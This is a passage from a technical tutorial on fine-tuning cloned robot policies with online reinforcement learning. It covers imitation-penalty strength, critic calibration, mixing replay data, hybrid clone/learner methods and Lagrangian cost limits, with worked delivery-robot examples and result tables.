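| 0.5 | 0.97 | 9.94 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 2.33 |

At α = 10, the agent earns about as much reward as the expert but incurs a fifth more cost. At α = 0.5, it behaves almost like the reward-maximising expert. No finite α keeps the agent within the cost limit of 0.1, even with a perfect clone.

Unlike TD3+BC, a plain KL penalty doesn't adjust for the scale of the rewards, so a penalty strength that worked on one task is a poor guide to another unless both use the same reward scale.

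The robot's rewards are known exactly, so a weak penalty does not reduce its reward. With a weak penalty, an agent that has to learn its critic from data can also lose reward, as the experiments below show.

### Why a constant penalty creates a ceiling

Suppose an agent chooses a single number $a$ and the value of its choice is $-a^2$, so the best action is 0. The demonstrations centre on 2. With a squared-error penalty of weight $\beta$, the agent maximises

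$$-a^2-\beta(a-2)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $-2a-2\beta(a-2)=0$, so

$$a=\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$, the agent stops at 1, halfway between the centre of the demonstrations at 2 and the best action at 0. At $\beta=0.1$ it reaches 0.18, and at $\beta=9$ only 1.8. These are the exact optima of the objective, so neither longer training nor more demonstrations centred on 2 would help.

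*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this happens in general. If the recorded action is not the best one and the imitation term has any weight, training converges to a policy that is strictly worse than the best policy. At the best action, the value has zero slope, but the imitation term still has a slope towards the recorded action, so training cannot settle there.

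A KL penalty also leaves some probability on every inferior action that the reference policy sometimes takes. A weighted likelihood loss like AWAC's leaves some probability on every inferior action in the data, as long as the weights are finite.

The squared-error proof assumes one recorded action per state. When recorded actions vary, the squared error favours their average, so consistent mistakes create a ceiling but mistakes that cancel out, such as small wobbles of a steering wheel, need not. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss. In the example above, the lost value is 1 at $\beta=1$ but only 0.03 at $\beta=0.1$.

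In the paper's two-dimensional version of the example, the best action is (0, 0) and the 10,000 recorded actions are scattered around (2, 2). The researchers trained a policy with each of three imitation terms: squared error, KL and likelihood. All three policies stopped between the recorded actions and the best one. The likelihood policy came closest to the best action, but possibly because its imitation term gave more weight to better actions, so the test doesn't show that likelihood terms generally allow better final performance.

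### Replacing inferior demonstrations

The remedy in that paper, proximal action replacement (PAR), changes which action the agent imitates. The candidates for each recorded state are the recorded action and the action of a slowly updated copy of the agent's policy. PAR finds the direction in which the critic's value rises most steeply from the agent's current action, and the agent imitates whichever candidate lies closer to that direction.

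If the critic is wrong, this could lead the agent far from the data. PAR therefore reduces the weight on a substituted action $\hat a$ when its value is unusual for that state:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|Q(s,\hat a)-V(s)|}{\tau\,\sigma(s)}\right)$$

Here $V(s)$ and $\sigma(s)$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the values of recorded actions in state $s$, and $\tau$ sets how tolerant the rule is. In the experiments, PAR started only halfway through training, when the critic had already learned from the data.

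The researchers tested PAR on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline RL, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" datasets come from a partly trained policy, the "medium-replay" datasets contain all the data collected while training that policy, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix medium and expert data. The table shows averages over nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping.

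| Base method | Without PAR | With PAR |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 87.7 |
| IQL (weighted likelihood) | 77.0 | 82.0 |
| EDP (diffusion policy) | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| SSAR (strength varies by state) | 89.1 | 90.9 |

On average, the gains were largest on medium-replay data and smallest on medium-expert data, as the theorem would suggest, because medium-replay data contain more inferior actions. The largest single gain was on Hopper's medium data, where TD3+BC's score rose from 59.3 to 101.8. SSAR, a 2025 method that already relaxes the constraint where the data are poor, gained the least. On mazes with sparse rewards, PAR raised TD3+BC's score only from 0.2 to 2.0, so the ceiling was not TD3+BC's main problem there.

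Much of the benefit depends on the cautious weighting. Without it, the average score for the modified TD3+BC fell to 74.3, slightly below plain TD3+BC, because performance on the medium-expert datasets dropped sharply. Removing recorded actions that pointed away from higher value, without replacing them, gave an average of 78.7. The tolerance $\tau$ also needs careful tuning on narrow data. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, raising it from 0.3 to 2 reduced the score from 111.6 to 81.5, below the 98.0 of plain TD3+BC.

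PAR needs continuous actions, and the experiments measured only reward. It would be risky to use with a safety-constrained expert, because such an expert deliberately gives up some reward for safety, and a critic trained on reward alone would mark those safe actions for replacement.

### How the number of demonstrations affects the strength

When the expert is good, the ceiling it sets on performance matters less, and the main concern is how accurately the cloned policy matches the expert. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* works out in three steps what this implies for the strength of a KL penalty.

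The first bounds the clone's error. For $N$ demonstrations of a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the divergence from the expert $\pi_E$ to the smoothed clone $\pi_0$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{traj}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_0)\lesssim\frac{SAH}{N}$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* also proves a matching lower bound, so no other way of learning from the same demonstrations can improve on this rate in general.

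The second step adds an imperfect expert and imperfect optimisation to the reward bound from the previous section. Let $J_r^*$ be the highest possible expected reward, $\varepsilon_E$ the expert's shortfall from it, and $\varepsilon_{RL}$ the amount by which the agent misses the optimum of the regularised objective. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J_r^*-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon_E+\varepsilon_{RL}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{traj}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

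Setting $\alpha=\varepsilon_{RL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{traj}}(\pi_E\|\pi_0)$ makes the last term equal to $\varepsilon_{RL}$. The divergence shrinks like $1/N$, so $\alpha$ can grow in proportion to $N$. For a target accuracy $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ is of order $N\varepsilon/(SAH)$.

The third step counts online episodes. A stronger penalty makes the regularised problem easier, because the objective then curves more sharply around its optimum. The algorithm in the paper needs about $H^5S^2A/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ episodes, and substituting the chosen $\alpha$ gives

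$$\frac{H^6S^3A^2}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

again up to logarithmic factors. Without demonstrations, the number of episodes also grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, but there is no $N$ to divide by. The gain depends on an algorithm that can exploit the penalty. An earlier one from the same line of research needs of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes whatever the strength, so demonstrations would not speed it up.

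Suppose the engineer of the delivery robot accepts a loss of 0.1 in reward from the clone's errors. With twenty recorded trips, the divergence is 0.046, so the strength of the imitation term can be as high as about 2.2. With 200 trips in nearly the expert's proportions (67 short cuts and 133 detours), the divergence falls to 0.005 and the strength can rise to about 20.

The engineer can calculate these figures only because the expert's probabilities are known. The paper's bound, with its constants, gives a divergence of about 82 for twenty trips at 95% confidence, compared with the actual 0.046. The bound shows how the strength should scale, but an engineer who used it to set α would get a penalty far too weak to matter.

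The guarantee also requires the expert to fall short of the best policy by at most $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy. The safety-constrained robot expert earns 8.67 and the best unconstrained policy earns 10, so the guarantee doesn't apply when $\varepsilon$ is below about 2.67. The theory has no cost limit, so the reward the expert gives up for safety counts as a lack of skill. When the expert really is mediocre, increasing the strength with the number of recordings is a bad idea, because it holds the agent more firmly to an accurate copy of a poor policy.

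### Fixed and decaying weights

If the right strength depends on the quality of both the expert and the critic, a single fixed value is unlikely to suit every task. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained TD3+BC agents offline with a weight of 0.4 on the squared error, then continued training them online with different weights. Keeping the weight at 0.4 prevented sudden drops in performance but made learning very slow. Setting it to zero worked well for a hopping robot trained on random data, but performance collapsed immediately for agents trained on the medium and medium-expert data for the same robot.

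In the experiments, no single weight on the imitation term worked for every dataset. The best weight was usually higher when the data were narrow or the agent was already close to expert level, and lower when the data were varied or the agent still had a lot to learn.

One reason to start with a high weight and reduce it later is that the critic needs time to learn. *Improving TD3-BC* trained agents offline for a million steps with a weight of 0.4, then froze the critic and trained only the policy for another 250,000 steps with a weight of 0.08. For comparison, it also trained agents with a weight of 0.08 from the beginning.

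| Dataset | 0.4 only | 0.08 from the start | 0.4, then 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 48.5 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 56.6 | 14.8 | 100.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 55.2 | 90.6 | 100.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 83.3 | 5.0 | 89.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 112 | 2.9 | 112.4 |

On most datasets, a weight that ruined learning at the start did no harm later, and on some it produced large gains. The paper suggests that the critic first learns accurate values close to the recorded actions and can then generalise a little further out. Freezing the critic in the second phase matters because its errors can return if it keeps learning. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the score was 112.7 with the critic frozen and 3.9 without freezing.

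The reduction can also be too large. On the medium-expert data, the lower weight reduced the score from 91.5 to 63.0 for HalfCheetah and from 101.6 to 69.3 for Hopper, so the researchers left the weight at 0.4 for those datasets. They discovered this by testing the policies in the simulator. An engineer with a real robot often can't compare weights this way, because running an agent whose weight is too low may cause the kind of accident the imitation term is supposed to prevent.

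For online training, the same researchers reduced the weight exponentially from 0.4 to 0.2 over about 245,000 steps. This is a much slower reduction per update than in DAPG's schedule, although each DAPG update uses a whole batch of experience. Scores on the medium datasets rose from 48.5 to 74.5 for HalfCheetah, from 56.6 to 93.7 for Hopper and from 83.3 to 105.5 for Walker2d. Training was reasonably stable on all of the twelve datasets except Hopper's medium-expert data, where the agent needed nearly the whole run to settle. All of these tasks give informative rewards at every step, so the results give little evidence about how fast to reduce the weight when rewards are sparse.

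### Adjusting the weight to performance

A decay schedule follows the clock, whether or not the agent is ready. Zhao and colleagues instead adjust the weight $\beta$ after each episode according to the return:

$$\Delta\beta=K_P\,(R_{\text{avg}}-R_{\text{target}})+K_D\,\max(0,\,R_{\text{avg}}-R_{\text{current}})$$

$R_{\text{avg}}$ is a moving average of recent returns and $R_{\text{current}}$ is the latest return. The target is 1.05 on a scale where the expert scores about 1. While the agent is below the target, the first term is negative and lowers the weight, which lets the agent depart further from the demonstrations to improve. If the latest return falls below the recent average, the second term raises the weight. The weight stays between 0 and 0.4.

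The full method also uses ten critics and discards 95% of the offline data before online training, so that new experience has more influence. On 12 D4RL datasets, it matched or beat the other methods Zhao and colleagues tested and avoided dramatic collapses in performance. Compared with weights chosen by hand for each dataset, the rule was slightly worse on only two. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, performance collapsed immediately without the adaptive term but not with it.

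The rule still needs tuning and a target return. Zhao and colleagues chose $K_P$ and $K_D$ by searching on two of the datasets, and for the robot hand they multiplied the offline weight and both constants by 20. When they set the target to the highest theoretically possible return instead of the expert's return, results were similar in most cases but less stable on Hopper's medium-expert data, because the weight fell faster.

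*Improving TD3-BC* reports that a simple decay, with no target return and only two critics, is about as stable as this method. A decay is therefore a sensible first choice, and the adaptive rule can be kept for tasks where performance drops suddenly and the engineer knows what return to expect.

The choice of target is especially important with a safety-constrained expert. If the engineer gave the delivery robot a target of 10, the weight would keep falling until the robot took the short cut on every trip. With the expert's own 8.67 as the target, and ignoring noise, the weight would settle near α = 10, where the expected cost is 0.12. The clone loses some reward by waiting, which the agent makes up for with extra short cuts. Raising the weight when the agent is unsafe as well requires measuring cost.

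### Letting the reference move

In both of these methods, as in AWAC, the agent imitates a replay buffer that fills with its own actions. *Improving TD3-BC* starts online training with an empty buffer, so all the data in it come from the agent. Zhao and colleagues keep 50,000 steps from an offline dataset of a million, so after 250,000 online steps the original data make up only a sixth of the buffer. The expert's influence therefore weakens much faster than one would expect from the coefficient.

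*Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that constraining the policy to the original data is too conservative for online learning. Its method, TD3-C, instead limits the distance between the agent's policy and a slowly updated copy of that policy. *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no demonstrations. It trains a generative model on the agent's own experience to propose several actions, and the agent imitates the one with the highest estimated value.

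A moving reference removes the limit on the agent's total distance from the expert. In the one-dimensional example with $\beta=1$, if the reference moves to the agent's latest action after each round, the agent goes from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25, and approaches 0. The penalty still protects against sudden collapse by limiting the size of each step, but a moving reference is unsuitable if the imitation term is meant to preserve something that the reward leaves out.

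### Recognising a wrong strength from the training curves

Three curves help to diagnose the strength of the imitation term: the return, the KL divergence from the reference in the states the agent visits, and the log loss on held-out demonstrations. The return is best measured without exploration noise and over several episodes, because single episodes vary a lot. Zhao and colleagues, for example, ran ten test episodes after every 5,000 steps.

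When the imitation term is too weak, the return typically drops soon after online training begins, while the divergence and the demonstration loss climb quickly. The return may recover if rewards are frequent enough. With sparse rewards it may stay low, because the agent has lost the behaviour that led it to the reward.

When the imitation term is too strong, the return stays close to the clone's or levels off early, and the other two curves barely move. A poor critic or a lack of exploration can also cause a plateau. To check whether the imitation term is the cause, the engineer can copy the agent and continue training the copy in a simulator with half the weight on the term. If the return then rises steadily, the imitation term was limiting it.

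At a suitable strength, the return rises while the divergence grows gradually and levels off. The demonstration loss may rise a little as the agent improves on the expert. It can also fall at first, as it does for the delivery robot at α = 10, where the agent drops the clone's useless waits.

The two measures of closeness don't always rise together. If the divergence rises but the demonstration loss doesn't, the agent still copies the expert in familiar states but now spends time in other states. If the demonstration loss rises much faster than the divergence, the agent has probably dropped something the expert often does. At α = 0.5, the robot's divergence from the clone is still below 1, but its demonstration loss has more than tripled because it has almost stopped taking the detour. Its return of 9.94 looks excellent, but its expected cost is nearly three times the limit. On any task with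 hazards, cost should therefore be plotted separately from return.

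## Moving from the cloned policy to online learning

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed that an agent with a good starting policy can get much worse as soon as it starts learning online without an imitation term. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls this policy collapse. In its experiments with simulated walking robots, the collapse was temporary, and after 200,000 online steps agents without the term had caught up with or overtaken those that kept it. A temporary drop in performance only wastes time in a simulator, but a real robot would drop parts and hit the table until it recovered.

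### How the drop happens

Behaviour cloning produces a policy but no critic, so actor-critic algorithms usually start with a randomly initialised one. Suppose the delivery robot's clone nearly always takes the detour, and the new critic happens to assign values of 0.3 to waiting, 0.1 to the detour and −0.2 to the short cut. The first policy update makes waiting more likely. Waiting earns nothing, and further trips would correct the critic's estimate, but by then the policy has changed. If rewards are sparse, the agent may no longer reach the reward that would correct the critic.

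In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) explain that performance drops because training replaces the clone with a policy that is best according to a random critic. They note that many algorithms that learn from demonstrations need millions of steps to match the clone's performance again.

Offline RL does produce a critic, but its values are reliable only near the data. Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of the critic's errors away from the data. They trained an agent on Hopper's medium data, then kept the critic fixed and updated the policy using states from a dataset collected by a random policy. The agent gathered no new experience, yet its performance fell well below its offline score. The same happened with two other offline methods, and the fall was steepest with AWAC.

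Once the policy follows a wrong value estimate, it reaches states missing from the dataset, where the critic is even less reliable. Bellman updates then pass any overestimates back to earlier states. This is consistent with the results in *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where collapse was worse on the medium datasets than on the more varied medium-replay datasets, even though the agents started from similar performance.

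A critic can also be too pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline RL method, lowers the values of actions that the data don't contain. Suppose the detour earns 8 and crossing the grass earns 6, but a pessimistic critic values them at 3 and 1. The ranking is correct, so the offline policy still takes the detour. When the robot first tries the grass, the critic raises the grass's value towards 6. Once that value passes 3, the policy switches to the grass, the worse route, until further trips correct the detour's value too.

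In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this in a simulated task where a robot picks up an object using camera images. Performance dropped when online training began and recovered while the critic's values rose to a realistic range. A cost critic can make similar errors, which matter more when the agent has to stay within a limit.

### Correcting the critic before the policy moves

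The simplest remedy is a burn-in period, which Yu and Zhang trace to robotics work from 2018. The cloned policy stays fixed while it acts and the critic learns from the results. Policy updates begin only when the critic's loss is low. This replaces the critic's random values with learned ones, but only for actions the clone takes.

Cal-QL corrects a pessimistic critic during offline training. CQL adds this term to the critic's loss:

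$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Minimising it lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the recorded actions. Cal-QL changes the first part to

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big]$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the return that the recorded behaviour earned from state $s$. Once a value falls below $V^\mu(s)$, this term no longer pushes it down. If all the delivery robot's recordings show the detour, $V^\mu$ is 8, and a trip across the grass that earns 6 no longer looks like an improvement.

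Nakamoto and colleagues compared methods on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. Scores in the table are out of 100. Regret is the average shortfall during online training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| AWAC | 16 | 20 | 0.82 |
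| SAC with the offline data, no pretraining | – | 23 | 0.86 |

On the pen-turning task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL's correction matters most when the data lack variety. In a maze where every recording followed one route, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied recordings of the same maze, the two methods performed about equally well.

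Cal-QL needs recorded rewards, and successful demonstrations alone may not be enough to train it well. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, trained it on 50 successful demonstrations of a real robot inserting a peg. Before any online practice, it succeeded on 10% or 20% of attempts, depending on whether it sampled its actions, while a policy cloned from the same demonstrations succeeded on 70%.

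Yu and Zhang discard the offline critic and build a new one from the policy $\pi_0$:

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi_0(a\mid s)+Z(s)$$

Yu and Zhang fit $Z(s)$ to the recorded rewards. It shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy under a critic is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, which here gives back $\pi_0$. The starting policy is therefore optimal under its own critic, and the first update should not change it. During online training, a network that also depends on the action replaces $Z$, so the critic can learn which actions are better. When they repeated their policy-only test with the new critic, their agent kept its offline score, and the score of an agent pretrained with CQL declined much more slowly than before.

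### Mixing demonstrations with new experience

A second choice is how to mix the demonstrations with the agent's own experience. In a shared replay buffer, the agent's experience gradually dilutes the demonstrations. RLPD, introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith et al., 2023), instead draws half of every training batch from the old data and half from new experience. This prevents the dilution and also keeps a large old dataset from crowding out new experience.

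RLPD also applies layer normalisation to the critic, which rescales the signals inside the network. Ball and colleagues show that this gives

$$|Q(s,a)|\le\|w\|$$

where $w$ is the vector of weights in the final layer. The critic can still overrate an unfamiliar action, but its value is unlikely to be far above those in the data. Unlike a KL penalty, this doesn't discourage the agent from trying new actions. With only 22 human demonstrations on the robot-hand tasks, RLPD outperformed the best earlier method. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of them. The exact share of old data mattered less, though half was the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance.

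*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. RLPD has no pretraining, so the agent starts with none of the clone's skill, which can be a serious handicap on hard tasks. In simulations by Dodeja and colleagues, RLPD learned to lift a cube but never succeeded at putting a can in a bin or fitting a square nut onto a peg.

Mixing offline and new data doesn't by itself protect a pretrained policy. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that collapse still occurred when each batch contained fixed shares of the two. Agents that kept the imitation term improved faster when the researchers discarded the offline dataset, so that the term applied only to new experience. The related method warm-start RL (WSRL) fills the buffer with fresh runs of the pretrained policy before making any updates.

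### Letting the clone start each episode

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), or JSRL, leaves the clone unchanged and uses it as a guide. In an episode of $H$ steps, the guide acts for the first $h$ steps and a separate learner acts for the rest. $h$ starts close to $H$ and decreases each time their combined performance reaches a threshold, until the learner controls the whole episode. A simpler variant switches from the guide to the learner at random times.

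Suppose a robot has 200 steps to insert a peg. If the cloned guide policy brings the peg to the hole and the learner takes over for the last 20 steps, even clumsy movements sometimes succeed, so the learner finds the sparse reward. When the handover moves to 40 steps before the end, the learner's critic can already estimate which positions near the hole are promising. The clone keeps its skill because training never updates it.

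The method works only if the guide reaches useful states often enough. It also has the least trained policy control the end of the task. In peg insertion, the robot is pressing against the board at that point, so an engineer should limit the contact force before the first handover.

### Keeping both policies

In JSRL, the time step determines which policy acts. Other methods get an action from both policies at every step and use a critic to choose between them. Policy expansion (PEX, 2023) samples one of the two actions, giving a higher probability to the one with the higher estimated value. Imitation-bootstrapped RL (IBRL, 2024) always takes the higher-valued action, and also uses the higher-valued of the two proposals when updating the critic. IBRL's critic starts from random weights, so it relies on demonstrations in the replay buffer to learn that the clone's actions are good.

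Q2RL, the method that Dodeja and colleagues propose, first estimates a critic from the clone itself. It assumes that the clone chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-\alpha\log Z(s)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging both sides over the clone's actions gives $-\alpha\mathcal{H}(s)=V(s)-\alpha\log Z(s)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy (the average of $-\log\pi$) and $V$ is the average return from that state. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

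$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(s)$$

The clone supplies the last two terms. To estimate $V$, Q2RL runs the clone, typically for 30 to 100 episodes, and records its returns.

Q2RL keeps one frozen copy of this critic to evaluate the clone's actions and continues training a second copy, which evaluates the learner's actions. At each step, the robot takes whichever action has the higher value. The last two terms cancel on average over the clone's actions, so the robot uses the learner's action roughly where the learner's critic predicts a higher return than the clone usually gets. A small cloning term also keeps the learner near the clone.

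Dodeja and colleagues tested Q2RL on simulated tasks with five training runs each. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training. For the first three tasks, the online buffer contained no demonstrations.

| Task | Clone | Cal-QL | WSRL | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 69 | 23 | 64 | 50 | 91 |
| Turning a pen | 90 | 93 | 98 | 95 | 93 |
| Opening a door | 50 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 87 |
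| Can, without demonstrations online | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Can, with demonstrations online | 60 | – | – | 54 | 85 |
| Square nut, without demonstrations online | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Square nut, with demonstrations online | 58 | – | – | 94 | 81 |

Q2RL's main advantage is that it loses little of the clone's skill. With demonstrations available, it succeeded in 76% of attempts at the can task and 60% at the nut task after 100,000 steps, compared with 2% and 0% for IBRL. By the end, IBRL did better on the nut task. The tests without demonstrations put IBRL at a disadvantage because it depends on them, and Dodeja and colleagues also simplified the inputs to IBRL's policy. WSRL beat Q2RL at opening the door, but it did so by exploiting the simulator with movements a real hand couldn't make.

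The researchers then trained a real robot arm, starting from policies cloned from 50 to 100 demonstrations. In the kitting task, the robot had to collect two parts from bins. After training the clone, the researchers changed the number and position of the parts.

| Task | Clone | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a pipe | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Kitting with rearranged parts | 35% | 0% | 70% |

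Dodeja and colleagues report that training took one to two hours of robot practice, with a maximum of 2.5 hours. A person reset the scene and marked successes. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts with the best saved version of the policy. The difference between 95% and 100% is therefore a single attempt, but the gains on the other two tasks are too large to be chance. While IBRL was learning to insert the peg, the arm twice pushed so hard that it shut down, which never happened with Q2RL.

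On the pipe task, the trained system typically used the clone to grasp and align the pipe and the learner to push it in. Removing the separate frozen critic made performance much worse. Initialising the learner's critic from the clone made little difference to success, but Dodeja and colleagues keep this step because it makes early behaviour safer. Q2RL needs action probabilities, which diffusion policies don't normally provide.

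The formula for $Q$ uses the expert's preferences as estimates of reward, which is wrong for a safety-constrained expert. For the delivery robot's smoothed clone with $\alpha=1$, the estimates are 8.1 for the short cut, 8.7 for the detour and 6.0 for waiting, but the true rewards are 10, 8 and 0. The detour starts with the highest estimate because the expert takes it most often. Once the learner's critic has learned that the short cut earns 10, the robot will choose the short cut whenever the learner proposes it.

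### Cloning with more varied actions

All these methods start from a clone that is already trained, whereas Wagenmaker and colleagues change how the clone is trained. If an expert takes some action 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that twenty recordings will not include it. A plain clone then gives the action probability zero, and an agent that learns only by running the clone never tries it. Adding random actions everywhere would fix this, but it would also make the agent act worse in states where the demonstrations are clear.

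Their method, posterior behavioural cloning, adds variety only where the expert's behaviour is uncertain. For discrete actions, it mixes the plain clone with the smoothed clone from the delivery robot example, whose extra randomness shrinks as the number of recordings grows. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps plain cloning's guarantee on reward, up to a constant factor. The mixture also gives each rare expert action a probability of at least about $1/(A+H)$ times the expert's, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the horizon.

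For continuous actions, the method trains many networks on random resamples of the demonstrations. Before cloning the recorded actions, it adds more noise to them where the networks disagree.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the new clone succeeded on 24% of attempts and a plain clone on 22%. Wagenmaker and colleagues then ran each clone 2,000 times, trained a critic on the results, and used the critic to choose among several actions sampled from the clone. Success rose to 63% with the new clone, 36% with the plain clone and 48% with a clone with equal noise everywhere. They also tested the procedure on a real robot arm putting toy corn in a pot, with ten demonstrations and 100 practice runs. The new clone improved from 7 to 13 successes out of 20, and the plain clone from 3 to 5.

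The improvement may come from giving the critic a wider choice of actions after the practice data is collected, rather than from better exploration. On a cube-lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one clone to collect the data and the other to propose actions afterwards. Success was 83% when the plain clone collected the data and the new clone proposed the actions, and 29% when they swapped roles.

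### Using preferences instead of rewards

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) describes BRIDGE, an algorithm for online training on tasks that have no reward function. BRIDGE first clones the expert and estimates how the environment behaves. It then considers only policies whose trajectories are close to the clone's, within a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ demonstrations. In each round, it picks the two of these policies whose comparison should be most informative and generates a trajectory from each. An expert chooses the better trajectory, and BRIDGE uses that choice to update its estimate of what the expert values.

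Regret here is the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds. Macuglia and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\,\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state-action pair that it visits at all. With a fixed number of rounds, regret approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. The first term falls slowly until demonstrations outnumber rounds. For 1,000 rounds, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations reduces it by a factor of only about 2.6, while going from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces it by a factor of about 8.

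The proof assumes that the expert is optimal and that the learner knows which features of a trajectory matter. In four small simulated environments, BRIDGE had lower regret than cloning alone or preference learning from scratch. Too large a radius wasted the demonstrations, and too small a radius could exclude the best policy. The permitted set contains only policies near the clone and has no cost limit, although Macuglia and colleagues call it safe.

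### A starting procedure

The following order suits a clone that already succeeds fairly often on a task with a measurable reward.

1. Save a frozen copy of the clone and run it for 50 to 100 episodes. Record its return, and its cost if the task has hazards.
2. Train a critic on these runs while the policy stays fixed. Include the demonstrations if they have rewards.
3. Compare the critic's predictions with actual returns on runs that it has not seen. Continue training it alone until the two are on the same scale.
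4. Keep demonstrations and new experience in separate buffers, and draw half of each batch from each.
5. Begin policy updates with an imitation term, or let the critic choose between the frozen clone and a learner. Use layer normalisation in the critic.
6. Save the policy at every test, so that a good version can be restored after a drop.

If the clone rarely succeeds, its runs contain little reward for the critic to learn from, so the first thing to try is more demonstrations. If the clone reliably gets close to the goal but fails at the end, it can control the early part of each run, with the policy being trained online taking over for the last few steps.

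Problems often appear in the critic's values before they appear in the return. If the critic's average value jumps while the return falls, the critic was probably too pessimistic, and the engineer should restore the last good policy and train the critic alone for longer. If its values exceed the highest possible return, such as a value of 5 on a task whose only reward is 1 for success, it is overestimating. If the policy moves quickly away from the clone while the critic still predicts returns badly, the policy is following the critic's errors. With two policies, the equivalent sign is that the robot uses the clone less and less while success falls.

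A few bad episodes are weak evidence that the policy has got worse. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time will usually score between 50% and 90% in a test of 20 episodes. With 100 episodes, the usual range is about 61% to 79%, so a longer test is worth running before undoing an update, unless the robot is already doing something dangerous.

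## Keeping to a cost limit while learning online

Recording the expert under a stricter cost limit gives the clone a safety margin, but online training can remove it. Suppose the delivery robot has to keep its expected cost within 0.1 and learns from an expert held to 0.05, who takes the short cut on one trip in six. A perfect clone of this expert also has an expected cost of 0.05, well within the robot's limit. When the robot starts to maximise reward under a KL penalty of strength α = 2, the odds that it takes the short cut rise by a factor of about 2.7. It then takes the short cut on 35% of trips, which raises its expected cost to 0.106, above the limit.

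A strength of 2.2 would have kept the robot just within the limit. But the engineer can find that number only by measuring cost, and doubling the rewards would double the strength needed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that in offline-to-online training, a policy that collects new data has to meet the same safety requirements as any other system operating online.

### Putting a price on cost

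The standard remedy is to charge the agent a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and adjust the price until the agent meets the limit. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, and the constrained problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big]$$

The policy maximises reward minus the charge at the current price. The algorithm then measures the policy's cost and updates the price with step size $\eta$:

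$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

SAC-Lagrangian (SAC-Lag), the constrained version of SAC, trains one critic for reward, $Q_r$, and another for cost, $Q_c$. Its policy favours actions with a high $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over the cost limit and falls while it is under.

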